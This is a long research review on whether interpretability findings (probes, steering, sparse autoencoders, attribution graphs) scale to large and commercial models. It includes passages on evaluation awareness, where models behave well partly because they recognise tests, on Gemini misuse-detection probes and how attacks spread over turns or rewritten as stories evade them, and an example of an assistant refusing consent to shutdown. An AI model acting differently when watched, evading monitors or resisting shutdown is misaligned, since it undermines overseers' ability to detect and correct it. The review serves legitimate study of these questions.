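With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC varies by 0.02 to 0.03 by chance, so the difference between the two largest Qwen models may be noise. The decline in Gemma 2, from 0.756 to 0.586, is much too large to be noise. Manek tested whether the models had memorised the benchmark or whether its text was unusually familiar to them, and found no sign of either.

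These results contradict the claim of a general trend more than they contradict the original measurements, because the models and scoring differed. Manek studied Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, while Chaudhary and colleagues studied Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. Manek also took the highest AUROC, so a layer with an AUROC of 0.1 would not stand out. Chaudhary and colleagues measured distance from chance (0.5), so the same layer would score 0.4 and count as a strong signal.

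The best layer for probing moved from near the end of the network in mid-sized models to near the beginning in the largest Qwen models. Chaudhary and colleagues had seen the same early peak in Qwen2.5-32B and another in their largest Gemma model, but they treated both as anomalies. A probe placed at the same relative depth in a larger model could therefore miss most of the signal. The probe readings were also a poor guide to what the models said, so a trend in them does not predict deceptive behaviour. Llama 3.2 1B had the strongest probe, but its answers were at chance, and 40% of them were in a format Manek couldn't score.

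### A probe trend with a test on larger models

In a more careful study, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (October 2026), Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with up to a million labelled examples for each of six tasks. In one task, the probe had to tell true statements from false ones that differed only in the answer, such as which branch of the armed forces a person served in. They measured each probe's error as *E* = 1 − AUROC.

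With a million labels, the error on true and false statements in the seven Qwen2.5 models fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. The fitted curve is

*E* = 0.15 × *N*⁻⁰·²²,

with *N* in billions, so each doubling of model size removes about 14% of the error. The standard error of the exponent is 0.02. No model was more than 0.012 from the curve.

Wu and Wei then tested whether such curves could predict larger models. They fitted each curve to the smallest three or more models in a family and predicted the next one. The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line drawn through the two largest models in the fit. In Qwen2.5, fitting six sizes instead of three raised the number of predictions that close from 7 of 12 to 10 of 12. This is evidence that extrapolation can work, but only over short steps, because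 the next model was usually two to three times larger. A difference of 0.02 is more than a third of the total error at 72 billion parameters.

The Qwen2.5 curve gives an error of 0.033 when extended to a trillion parameters, with a rough 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.05, calculated from the published fit in the same way as for Pythia. But that interval applies to a hypothetical trillion-parameter Qwen2.5, and the slope differs a great deal between families. The last column below shows the effect ten doublings, from 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, would have if each family's slope held.

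| Family | Error multiplied by, per doubling | Share of the error left after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 6% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.79 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.86 | 22% |
| OLMo 3 | 0.89 | 31% |
| Ministral 3 | 0.93 | 48% |

A closed model's family has no published slope, so the difference between 6% and 48% matters more for that model than the scatter of points around any one line.

The number of labels also changes the trend. With *D* labels, Wu and Wei found that the error is approximately

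*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) × *B* / (*B* + *D*√*N*),

where *E*(*N*) is the error with unlimited labels and *B* is 3,400 for Qwen2.5. With 400 labels, the formula gives an error of 0.48 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which is close to chance, and 0.28 for the largest. With a million labels, the errors are 0.18 and 0.06. A study with few labels therefore partly measures how quickly a probe learns, not how much information the model contains. The formula is only approximate, with a typical miss of 0.03 and a worst miss of 0.115.

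This may help explain why Manek found no steady trend in the same Qwen2.5 family. Manek built probes from 203 pairs and tested them on prompts from a different source, while Wu and Wei tested theirs on new examples of the same kind. Evaluation awareness may also be less orderly than truth. Finding out would require measuring both properties with the same probes and the same number of labels.

### Steering in three sizes of Llama 2

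Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, measured how much steering changes whether a chat model refuses a dangerous request. They subtracted a model's activations for compliant answers from those for refusals, averaged the differences, and added the result to one layer at a time while the model answered multiple-choice questions. They did this in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Steering had less effect in the larger models, and they fitted the largest effect in each model with

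*y* = 0.081 + 2.4 × exp(−0.42*x*),

where *x* is the parameter count in billions.

The formula gives 0.21 at 7 billion parameters, 0.09 at 13 billion, and 0.08 at both 70 billion and a trillion, because the exponential term is almost zero by 20 billion. Beyond 70 billion, the fit therefore only assumes that the effect stays the same. It has three constants for three data points, so it would match almost any three values that levelled off like these. This leaves no degrees of freedom, so there is no residual spread from which to calculate an uncertainty interval.

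The direction of the result may still be right, at least for refusal and for vectors of this strength. Ali and colleagues suspect that the additional computation in a larger model drowns out the added vector. They propose trying stronger vectors or steering several layers at once, which might restore the effect. Steering towards compliance worked better than steering towards refusal at every size, which they suggest is because post-training had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal. In this case, the relative position of the best layer did carry over across model sizes, at about 40% of the way through the network.

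### Sparse autoencoders up to GPT-4

People sometimes cite the scaling laws for SAEs as evidence that interpretability improves predictably up to frontier models. The main law, from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, actually describes what happens as the SAE gets larger while the language model stays the same. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, used SAEs that keep only the *k* most active features for each token and set the rest to zero. For one layer of GPT-4, the reconstruction error of an SAE with *n* features was

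*L*(*n*, *k*) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *n* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*).

Always guessing the average activation would give an error of 1. With 32 active features, the formula simplifies to about 1.5 × *n*⁻⁰·¹⁶ + 0.20. Halving the first term takes roughly 70 times as many features, and adding features doesn't reduce the 0.20. Gao and colleagues hadn't expected this minimum error, and suggest that some of the activity may be unstructured noise or another kind of structure that an SAE can't represent efficiently.

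They also compared models of increasing size with GPT-4's architecture and training setup, which is the relevant comparison for extrapolation. With *k* fixed at 32, larger models needed more features to reach the same error, and the exponent was worse. The design is good because little besides size changes. But without the parameter counts, outsiders can't use the trend to predict the error for another company's model.

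The largest SAE for GPT-4 had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of its features were dead (they had stopped activating), compared with about 65% of the 34 million features in Anthropic's SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet. To test how much information the GPT-4 SAE lost, Gao and colleagues replaced the activations of one GPT-4 layer with the SAE's reconstruction. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

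A more common score compares this loss with the loss after setting the activations to zero, and on that scale the same SAE recovers 98.2%. But setting a whole layer to zero damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well, so the 10% figure gives a better idea of what is missing. That figure covers a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the network, and passages of only 64 tokens. Gao and colleagues add that many features, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning.

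One of the trends Gao and colleagues found cannot continue. The number of tokens needed to train an SAE fully grew more slowly than the number of features *n*, as *n*⁰·⁶ in GPT-2 small and *n*⁰·⁶⁵ in GPT-4. They point out that if this continued, the training data per feature would approach zero. Training data also involves more than the number of tokens, and *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) models the combined effect of an SAE's size and the diversity of the activations it learns from.

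The choice of layer also matters. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted the law separately at all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using 844 published SAEs. The exponent varied between layers depending on the geometry of the activations, such as how many independent directions they vary in locally, and depth alone couldn't reliably account for it. Most layers had SAEs of only two sizes in common, which is enough to estimate a slope but not a floor. Even so, the result gives good reason not to apply GPT-4's exponent to GPT-4's other layers, much less to other models.

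### From shared words to shared themes

Some trends across model sizes are qualitative, with no single number to fit. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) asked which training texts contribute most to a particular answer. An influence function estimates how much more likely the answer would become if the training data included one more copy of a text. The researchers applied this method to four Anthropic research models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters.

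| Answer under study | Influential text for the smallest model | Influential text for the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant refuses to consent to being shut down | Political news containing the words "continue existing" | A story in which a spaceship's computer wants its crew to stay |
| A solution to a word problem about selling clips | A legal dispute over clips in a lift accident | A worked calculation of the average number of friends in a group |
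| A comic account of Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | A post about the band Nickelback, which the answer mentions | A satire about Brexit |
| A search algorithm with disguised variable names | Text repeating the letters A, B and C | The same algorithm in another programming language |

The influential texts mostly shared words with the answer for the smallest model, but shared its theme for the largest. In the smallest model, English texts that influenced an English answer had almost no influence on its Korean or Turkish translation, but their influence on the translations grew with model size. For simple facts, such as how economists measure inflation, the influential texts often contained the relevant information even for the smallest model.

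Grosse and colleagues didn't always show the most influential text, so their examples make the change look neater than it is. For the word problem they showed the largest model's second most influential text, and for the algorithm its third. The largest model's abstraction also had limits, since a text's influence fell to almost nothing when its key phrases were in the opposite order.

The method itself also relies on extrapolation. Grosse and colleagues checked their influence estimates against a more direct calculation, but the largest language model in that check had 810 million parameters. The estimates for the 52-billion-parameter model assume that the approximation works equally well at 64 times that size. They also cover only the MLP layers and leave out attention. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*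 (2025) tested this shortcut on a model with about 1.6 million parameters and found that it lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523, but still concluded that it should be acceptable in large models. *Usable XAI* (2024) applied the same method to open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, which supports its use at those sizes but doesn't test the shift from words to themes.

Many of the answers came from an AI assistant that was larger than all four models and had gone through post-training. Grosse and colleagues studied only pretrained models, and because the patterns changed so much with size, they were unsure how far their conclusions applied to the assistant.

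### What breaks a trend

A trend that holds across small models can fail at larger sizes. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens, 10% of which came from a small set of texts repeated many times. With 122 repetitions, prediction error followed a power law up to about 100 million parameters and then rose well above it. A power law fitted only to the smaller models would have matched them closely but greatly underestimated the error of a model with 1 billion parameters. The researchers suspect that models above the threshold could memorise the repeated texts, and that this used up much of their capacity. With 1,220 repetitions, performance worsened at smaller sizes and had partly recovered by 1 billion parameters, so a line fitted during the decline would have overestimated the error at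 that size.

Repetition also damaged induction heads more than overall performance. When 3% of the training data was repeated at the most damaging frequency, models did only as well on the standard test for induction heads as models that were on average 32% smaller, while their general performance matched that of models at most 15% smaller. A change in how a developer removes duplicate texts could therefore alter a trend in attention heads even if the architecture stays the same.

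A smooth trend doesn't rule out a change in mechanism. Venkatesh reported that the mechanism Qwen2.5 models use to recall facts changes between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. If that is right, the change didn't show up in Wu and Wei's probe error for true and false statements, which has no jump across those sizes.

Architecture often changes along with size. Llama 2 70B uses grouped-query attention and the two smaller Llama 2 models do not, so the small difference in steering between 13 and 70 billion parameters could come from either size or attention type. Chaudhary and colleagues warn that mixture-of-experts models make consistent trends hard to establish. They included one such model, GPT-OSS-20B, and plotted it by its total parameter count.

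Post-training is harder to plot on an axis than model size. Wu and Wei studied base models, so their curves don't show how well probes work on assistants. Prompt format can also affect results, even when the weights stay the same. Chaudhary and colleagues tried three chat templates (the standard text placed around a user's message) on GPT-OSS-20B, and the default template gave a substantially stronger evaluation-awareness signal than the other two. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses models from 2022 to 2026 to examine how stable the relationship between pretraining compute and benchmark scores remains as post-training practice changes, but interpretability has no comparable record over time.

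Finally, a measured trend may flatten because the score is close to its maximum. Across the Qwen2.5 models, the remaining error shrinks by a steady proportion, although AUROC seems to level off as it rises from 0.82 to 0.94, so Wu and Wei plot the error on a logarithmic scale. This doesn't correct for wrong labels. If 4% of the labels of each kind are wrong at random, even a perfect probe will have a measured error of 0.04, more than the 0.033 that the Qwen2.5 curve gives for a trillion parameters. The measured trend would then flatten even if the probes kept improving.

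## Direct studies of very large and commercially deployed models

Guala advised testing every extrapolation in the target itself. Since 2023 a few organisations have done this with models that had at least 70 billion parameters or that customers were already using. Most of these models have closed weights, so their own developers studied them. How much each study shows depends on which part of the model the researchers examined, which inputs they used, and how much of the model's behaviour they could explain.

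### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied Chinchilla, a DeepMind research model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 attention heads each. They wanted to know whether the methods used to find the GPT-2 small circuit would work on a model more than 500 times as large.

Lieberum and colleagues took their task from MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high school biology to professional accounting. To answer a question, a model has to identify the right answer and then output its letter. The study covered only how Chinchilla does the second step.

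Lieberum and colleagues could not have studied multiple-choice answering in a smaller Chinchilla model. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the largest version did so 68% of the time. The smaller versions did no better than chance even on artificial questions that only required matching an option to a given token. The researchers suspect this is because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, and that the task isn't inherently hard for a small network.

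They began by measuring how much each component contributes directly to the output. In a transformer like Chinchilla,

logits = *W* × (sum of the outputs of all heads and MLPs) / *r*,

where *W* is a fixed matrix that converts the residual stream into token scores, and *r* is a rescaling factor. If *r* is held constant, the contributions of the components simply add up. The researchers then subtracted each component's average contribution to A, B, C and D. For example, a head that adds 2.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0 to the four letters has an average of 1.0, so its net contribution to A is +1.0.

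The researchers averaged these contributions over 128 prompts from six subjects in which Chinchilla did particularly well. Only 32 heads and 13 MLPs, less than 1% of the model's total, supplied 80% of the positive contributions to the right letter. To test these 45 components, the researchers ran Chinchilla on one question but replaced the components' outputs with those they had produced on another question. This recovered most of the model's usual accuracy on the second question.

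The 80% figure leaves out components that lower the score of the right letter, as the negative name mover heads do in GPT-2 small. It also covers only the last step before the output, and only the choice among four letters. It is therefore not the share of the task that the researchers explained, which would also include how Chinchilla determines the answer and that it should respond with a letter. Direct contributions also did not reliably predict what happened when the researchers replaced one component at a time. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects, which Lieberum and colleagues could not satisfactorily explain.

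### How the letter heads work

The researchers sorted the 32 heads into four rough groups by where they attend. *Correct letter heads* attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. *Single letter heads* mostly attend to the same letter whatever the question, and *uniform heads* attend to all four letters about equally. *Amplification heads*, which are late in the network, probably strengthen existing information. Chinchilla's good performance therefore seems to depend partly on heads that could not answer questions by themselves.

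The correct letter heads get their input from earlier heads, which attend to the text of the right answer and send information about it to the end of the prompt. The output heads all attended to the letters, although Lieberum and colleagues had thought that the model might copy each letter to the text of its answer and read it from there. Their account of these earlier steps is preliminary, and less complete than Wang and colleagues' account of GPT-2 small.

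Lieberum and colleagues examined the query and key vectors of the correct letter heads over 1,024 prompts to find out what information the heads use. They could reduce these vectors to three dimensions without harming performance on ordinary questions. They guessed that the three dimensions represented something like "Nth item in a list" and tested this by altering the questions.

| Change to the question | Result when using only the three dimensions |
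|---|---|
| Different punctuation between the options | No significant difference |
| No introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters in place of A, B, C and D | Recovers a third to a half of the performance, measured by prediction error |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 in place of the letters | The heads seem not to contribute, and Chinchilla itself does poorly |

The three dimensions therefore partly encode position in a list, but they also encode information specific to the letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues think such details matter for predicting how the heads will handle unusual inputs, such as options labelled 1, 2, C and D.

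This is good evidence that the methods can be run on a 70-billion-parameter model, and weaker evidence that they explain it as well as they explain smaller models. The researchers described their own results as "relatively noisy and at times contradictory". They found that the model used largely the same components on the artificial questions, which suggests that the account applies to more than six MMLU subjects. But they did not examine what these heads do in ordinary text.

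### One layer of Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, which was a commercial product, unlike the research model Chinchilla. They used the post-trained version that Anthropic was offering to customers at the time. Eight months earlier, the same team had trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer, and a major concern was that the method might not work on state-of-the-art models.

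Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the network. They chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer and so takes less compute to study, and they chose the middle of the network because they expected to find abstract features there. They counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the SAE | Share that were dead | Features that were not dead (approximate) |
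|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

Making the SAE 32 times as large produced only about 11 times as many live features. Some of the dead features may respond to things too rare to appear in 10 million tokens, but Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead features.

Each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations, using fewer than 300 features per token on average. Up to 35% was therefore unexplained, and the SAEs did not cover the other layers. Explained variance is also a poor guide to how much of the model's behaviour an SAE captures. The GPT-4 SAE, for example, scored well on one measure but had a large loss on another.

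Templeton and colleagues tested whether four features with straightforward meanings meant what they appeared to mean by having a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each. Strong activations nearly always matched the proposed meaning. Weaker ones were less specific. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, also responded weakly to similar bridges and other monuments. The features also responded to relevant images, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. The researchers chose these four features because they were easy to check, and warned that the four do not represent all the features.

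"Scaling Monosemanticity", a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, reported features related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, which attracted interest because of their possible use in safety. But the researchers cautioned against reading much into the existence of such features, because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet shows that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find readable features in a commercial model. But Anthropic withheld the model's size for safety and competitive reasons and left the units off some plots, so outsiders can't use the result to plot SAE quality against model size.

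### Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

An SAE on a single layer shows what the model represents there, but not how it computes an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a five-step method to try to follow the computation through every layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time.

1. They train a second network, with 30 million features across all layers, to do the work of the model's MLPs. The original model with this network in place of its MLPs is the *replacement model*.
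2. For a particular prompt, they copy the attention patterns from the original model and add *error nodes*, which make up for whatever the new features get wrong.
3. They work out how strongly each feature affects the others and the output, and discard the weak connections. The result is an *attribution graph*.
4. They group features with related meanings by hand, which gives a diagram simple enough to read.
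5. They suppress or add features in the original model to see whether it responds as the graph predicts.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The attribution graph contained both a shortcut and a two-step route through features for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a model that relied only on a memorised sentence would not be expected to change its answer in that way.

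In another example, the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Changing these features affected the final word only when the change was made at the line break. The researchers found planning features in about half of the poems they looked at. Either the model doesn't always plan its rhymes, or the replacement model lacks features for some of the planned words.

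Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They present the examples as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in a certain context but not how common it is.

Publishing a success rate of a quarter is unusually candid, but it's hard to apply that rate to other prompts because the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves whether the insight was satisfying. A developer who wants to understand why an assistant did something alarming in the middle of a long task can't assume a one in four chance of success, since the task may be very different from a one-line question about Dallas.

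The replacement model also leaves out much of what earlier circuit research tried to explain. Attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, so they can't show why a head attended to one token rather than another. In GPT-2 small, for example, an attribution graph could show that information about Mary reached the output, but not how the S-inhibition heads turned attention away from John.

Experiments on the original model provide a check, though some are less independent than they look. The researchers' method of intervening guarantees that the effects on features in earlier layers match the direct effects in the graph. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, as in the Sacramento example.

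Each attribution graph also describes a single prompt. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, instead look for one circuit per task. They record a model's activations on many inputs and use regression to find a sparse set of connections between components. This avoids the repeated interventions of other methods, which require more computation as models grow. Even so, the largest model they tested had 9 billion parameters. At present, the broadest statements about circuits come from studies of models of that size or smaller, while statements about commercial models tend to concern individual prompts.

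### Three billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking

Kimi K2 Thinking has public weights, so Goodfire, which did not develop the model, could study it. The model runs across eight GPUs, and the software that serves it splits and merges users' inputs to save time. Before training its SAE, Goodfire therefore had to modify this software to record the activations and track which token each one belonged to.

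The study recorded one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, about half the length of English Wikipedia. The compressed data took up about 33 terabytes. A machine with eight GPUs could process 14,000 tokens per second, and ten such machines could finish in six hours. Recording all 61 layers the same way would take about 2,000 terabytes, which helps explain why SAE studies of very large models often cover a single layer.

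Goodfire described this as an initial pass, and Gao and colleagues had used about 13 times as many tokens for their largest GPT-4 SAE. The steering worked on the model's written reasoning as the model produced it, so at least some features affect what the model does. Without an accuracy figure, though, we can't say whether the SAE is better or worse than those for Claude 3 Sonnet. The main contribution is practical, since it shows that a trillion-parameter model is no longer too large for this kind of research.

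### Probes that monitor Gemini

Probes are the clearest example of interpretability in a mass product, and one of the simplest techniques. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in public versions of Gemini. Because a probe uses activations the model already computes, it can cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having another language model check each prompt.

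The probes read one layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained most of them only on short prompts and conversations. They then tested the probes on very long prompts, which they made by adding code from public repositories to a short request. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, while the short attacks all had fewer than 10,000.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
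|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first two probes caught most short attacks and missed nearly all the long ones, although the model and the layer had not changed. The simplest probe shows why. It gives each token a score and takes the average,

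score = (1/*n*) × Σ **w** · **x**ⱼ,

where *n* is the number of tokens, **x**ⱼ is the activation at token *j*, and **w** is the direction the probe has learned. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens, each scoring 10, and every other token scores 0. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens it is about 0.001, so the attack disappears among the harmless code.

An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem important, but the weights must add up to 1. If one revealing token in a prompt of *n* tokens has an exponent of 8 in the weighting formula and the others have 0, it receives a weight of *e*⁸ / (*e*⁸ + *n* − 1). That is 75% when *n* is 1,000 and 0.3% when *n* is 900,000. In Kramár and colleagues' results, attention probes missed most attacks on long inputs and raised no false alarms, although the researchers write at one point that these probes raise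 too many alarms on such inputs.

The MultiMax probe uses the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions, so extra text can't dilute the signal. But a long prompt contains more harmless tokens that might score highly by chance, and one version of MultiMax flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The rolling attention probe is a compromise that computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. The researchers selected this design for further experiments, although several of the best designs were too close to separate statistically. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

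A false alarm rate of 1.2% is still high for a service with many users. Suppose the service receives a million harmless long prompts and 100 attacks. The rolling probe would catch about 97 of the attacks but also flag about 12,300 harmless prompts, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a system in which the probe handles the clear cases and the uncertain ones go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing on 8% of the prompts gave a lower error than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide.

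Better design could mostly fix the problem with long inputs, but other changes in the input remained difficult. The rolling probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, even though its training data included such attacks. It also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The researchers say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

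The failure on long prompts may be the study's most useful result for extrapolation. Much of the debate about small and large models concerns whether a finding holds in a different model, but this finding did not hold even in the same model under a change in how people might use it. Studying the target system directly therefore does not necessarily remove the need to extrapolate.

### Interpretability in current safety work

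Probes like these can be useful even if nobody knows how the model represents a cyberattack. Nanda, a researcher on the Gemini project, has argued for judging interpretability by this kind of usefulness. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he explained why his team now works on safety problems in today's models and measures progress on tasks with testable results.

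His first example was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where simple steering achieved more than complex methods. In such experiments, researchers take a model that behaves well in a safety test, suppress its internal signs of recognising the test, and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, its good behaviour depended at least partly on knowing it was being tested. A developer can do this on the model it is about to release instead of extrapolating from a smaller one. It still has to assume that suppressing the signal made the model treat the test as real use and didn't damage the model in some other way.

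Developers publish system cards with new models to describe their safety testing, and these reports have begun to influence how people outside the companies learn about interpretability. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide for general readers, takes its approach indirectly from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It first explains the linear probe, which it calls the "dumbest possible technique".

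The guide is also gloomy about the years before this change. It says that methods that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real ones, that features turned out to be vaguer than they had seemed, and that SAEs were generally no better than simpler methods at detecting lies. The first claim is too strong. Lieberum and colleagues found meaningful components in Chinchilla, and Lindsey and colleagues could predict how Claude 3.5 Haiku would respond to some interventions. Their explanations were incomplete, but that doesn't mean the methods failed. The weak activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are, however, consistent with the guide's claim that features are vaguer than they had seemed.

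Research on the more ambitious tools has continued alongside this practical work. *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, includes new work on SAEs that average over a whole turn of a conversation. The team asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague might share at a lab meeting. People who cite such updates as established findings about Claude claim more than the researchers did.

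According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It also began to assess how easy a model would be to monitor before adopting major changes to its algorithms. This could matter for interpretability because a probe or replacement model designed for one architecture may not work on the next.

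### From the model studied to the product

The studies report their coverage in ways that can't be combined.

| Study | Part of the model | Inputs | Coverage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues, Chinchilla | Mostly the last steps of one task | 128 prompts for the main measurement | 80% of positive direct contributions |
| Templeton and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | One layer | About 1,000 activations for each of four features | At least 65% of the variance in that layer |
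| Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku | All MLP layers, with attention patterns taken as given | Individual prompts chosen by the researchers | Satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts |
| Goodfire, Kimi K2 Thinking | One layer of 61 | 3 billion tokens | No figure |
| Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | One layer | Short, long and multi-turn prompts | 97% of long attacks caught by the rolling probe |

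None of these figures measures the share of the model's behaviour that researchers can explain. The probe's 97% is the highest number in the table, but the probe provides the least explanation. Several of the studies also used favourable inputs. Lieberum and colleagues used subjects in which Chinchilla did well, and Lindsey and colleagues published their successes. This is a sensible way to begin, since a mechanism is easier to find when the model performs a task reliably, but it means the results probably overstate how well the methods would work on a random sample of user requests.

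A study of a commercial model covers only one version of it. Templeton and colleagues studied the 3.0 version of Claude 3 Sonnet from March 2024, and Anthropic has since released several generations of Claude. Developers sometimes change a model's weights without changing its name. Kramár and colleagues cite Google's 2025 announcement of an improved Gemini 2.5 Flash, so that name alone does not identify a single set of weights. A probe detects a particular direction in a particular layer, and further training could change that direction without any visible sign. The developer can retest its probes after each update, but customers often can't tell whether it has done so.

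Outsiders can partly check some of these results. Anthropic published interactive attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and larger samples of feature activations for Claude 3 Sonnet, so readers can dispute its interpretation of a feature. They can't generate graphs for their own prompts, train another SAE on the same layer, or check the estimate that the graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. Other researchers can test Anthropic's claims about introspection in Claude only indirectly, in open models. Kimi K2 Thinking is the exception, because anyone with enough hardware can train an SAE on it and compare the results with Goodfire's.

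Mathur says that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for independent evaluators with access similar to that of employees. Such evaluators could repeat an experiment on the weights that customers are using, which outsiders cannot do from published details alone.

Without that access, results from an open model may mislead researchers about how a method performs in a product. Kramár and colleagues also tried their probes on open models with public datasets, where the test inputs resembled the training inputs. Ordinary attention probes did very well there, but the same design missed 88% of the long attacks on Gemini. An outsider with only the open-model results would have had good reason to recommend it.

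## Attempts to reproduce frontier-model findings in open models

Outsiders can't rerun an experiment on a closed model, so they look for the same result in a model whose weights they can download. In doing so, they extrapolate from a frontier system to a smaller or more open one. If the result doesn't appear, the open model may lack the ability, or the new experiment may have missed it. The main case so far began with Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), which announced that Claude can sometimes report on its own internal states.

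### Concept injection in Claude

A language model asked what it is thinking about will answer fluently, whether or not the answer has anything to do with its activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) addressed this problem by putting a known concept into the activations and checking whether the model reported it. Lindsey calls this form of steering *concept injection*.

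To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations at one layer just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words:

**v** = **a**(bread) − average of **a**(other words).

Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. While the model processed the question and generated its answer, Lindsey added α**v** to the residual stream at the same layer, where α sets the strength. Another Claude model graded the answers. A trial counted as a success only if it met four criteria.

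1. The model reports an injected thought.
2. It names the right concept.
3. It reports the injection before it mentions the concept.
4. Its answer is coherent.

The third criterion exists because a model steered towards a word may output the word, notice that it is out of place, and infer that it was steered. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and only then changed its answer.

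Lindsey used 50 words. At the best injection strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. They reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Other Claude versions did worse, and their success did not closely follow their general capability. None of the base models reported injected thoughts more often with an injection than without one, so Lindsey concluded that post-training is key to bringing the ability out.

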